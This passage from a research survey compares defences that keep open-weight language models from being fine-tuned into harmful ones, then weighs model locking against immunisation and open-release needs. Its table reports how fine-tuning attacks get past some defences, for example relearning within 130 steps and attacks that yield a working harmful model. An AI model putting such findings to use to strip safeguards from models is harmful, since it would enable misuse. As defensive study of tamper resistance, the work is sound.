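| DLR-Lock | MMLU −3.5 at 0.6B, −14.9 at 8B | At least 6.4 times the arithmetic at 0.6B, 13.3 times at 1.7B | Prompts take 1.22 to 2.35 times as long at 8B | Same multipliers as for harmless training; reversible for about the cost of locking |
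| SEAM | MMLU −5.0 at 8B | Within 1.5 points on most tasks | No added parameters | Many attacks ruin the model, but some produce a harmful, working one |
| TAR | MMLU −20.6 at 8B | Some learning, but no comparison with an undefended model | No added parameters | Relearning succeeded within 130 steps at all but the lowest learning rate |

No method in the table combines strong resistance with small losses in all three other columns. SpecDef comes closest when judged on the model's behaviour as released, but it removes trainability completely. BECON and SEAM preserve most of the model's trainability, but an attacker who can choose the training settings is more likely to defeat them.

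### When locking all training is acceptable

SpecDef and DLR-Lock aim for model locking, which is a different goal from immunisation. Sakamoto and colleagues define locking as keeping the released model's losses nearly unchanged while making the model much harder to adapt to any task. Under the definition in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, this would count as a failure, because the model also becomes harder to adapt to harmless tasks. A developer who reports that a lock "preserves utility" is therefore not counting trainability as part of utility.

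Releasing a model locked against fine-tuning can be reasonable when people want the weights for other purposes. Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patient data to another company, and let auditors inspect the exact model they are using. A developer might release a locked model for these users and fine-tune the original on request, after checking the customer's data. If the developer would otherwise have released no weights, a locked model still gives the public more. Users would need to be told about the lock before choosing the model, because they could not detect it from the benchmark scores.

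A defence that blocks fine-tuning defeats the purpose of open release when users choose open weights mainly to adapt them. Someone building a model for a language with few speakers can't rely on the developer to do the training. Safety researchers would also lose out, since they fine-tune models to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them.

Like a self-destructing model, a locked one achieves little if an unprotected model of similar quality is already available. Legitimate users who need to fine-tune would switch to that model, so the lock would only make the developer's model less useful.
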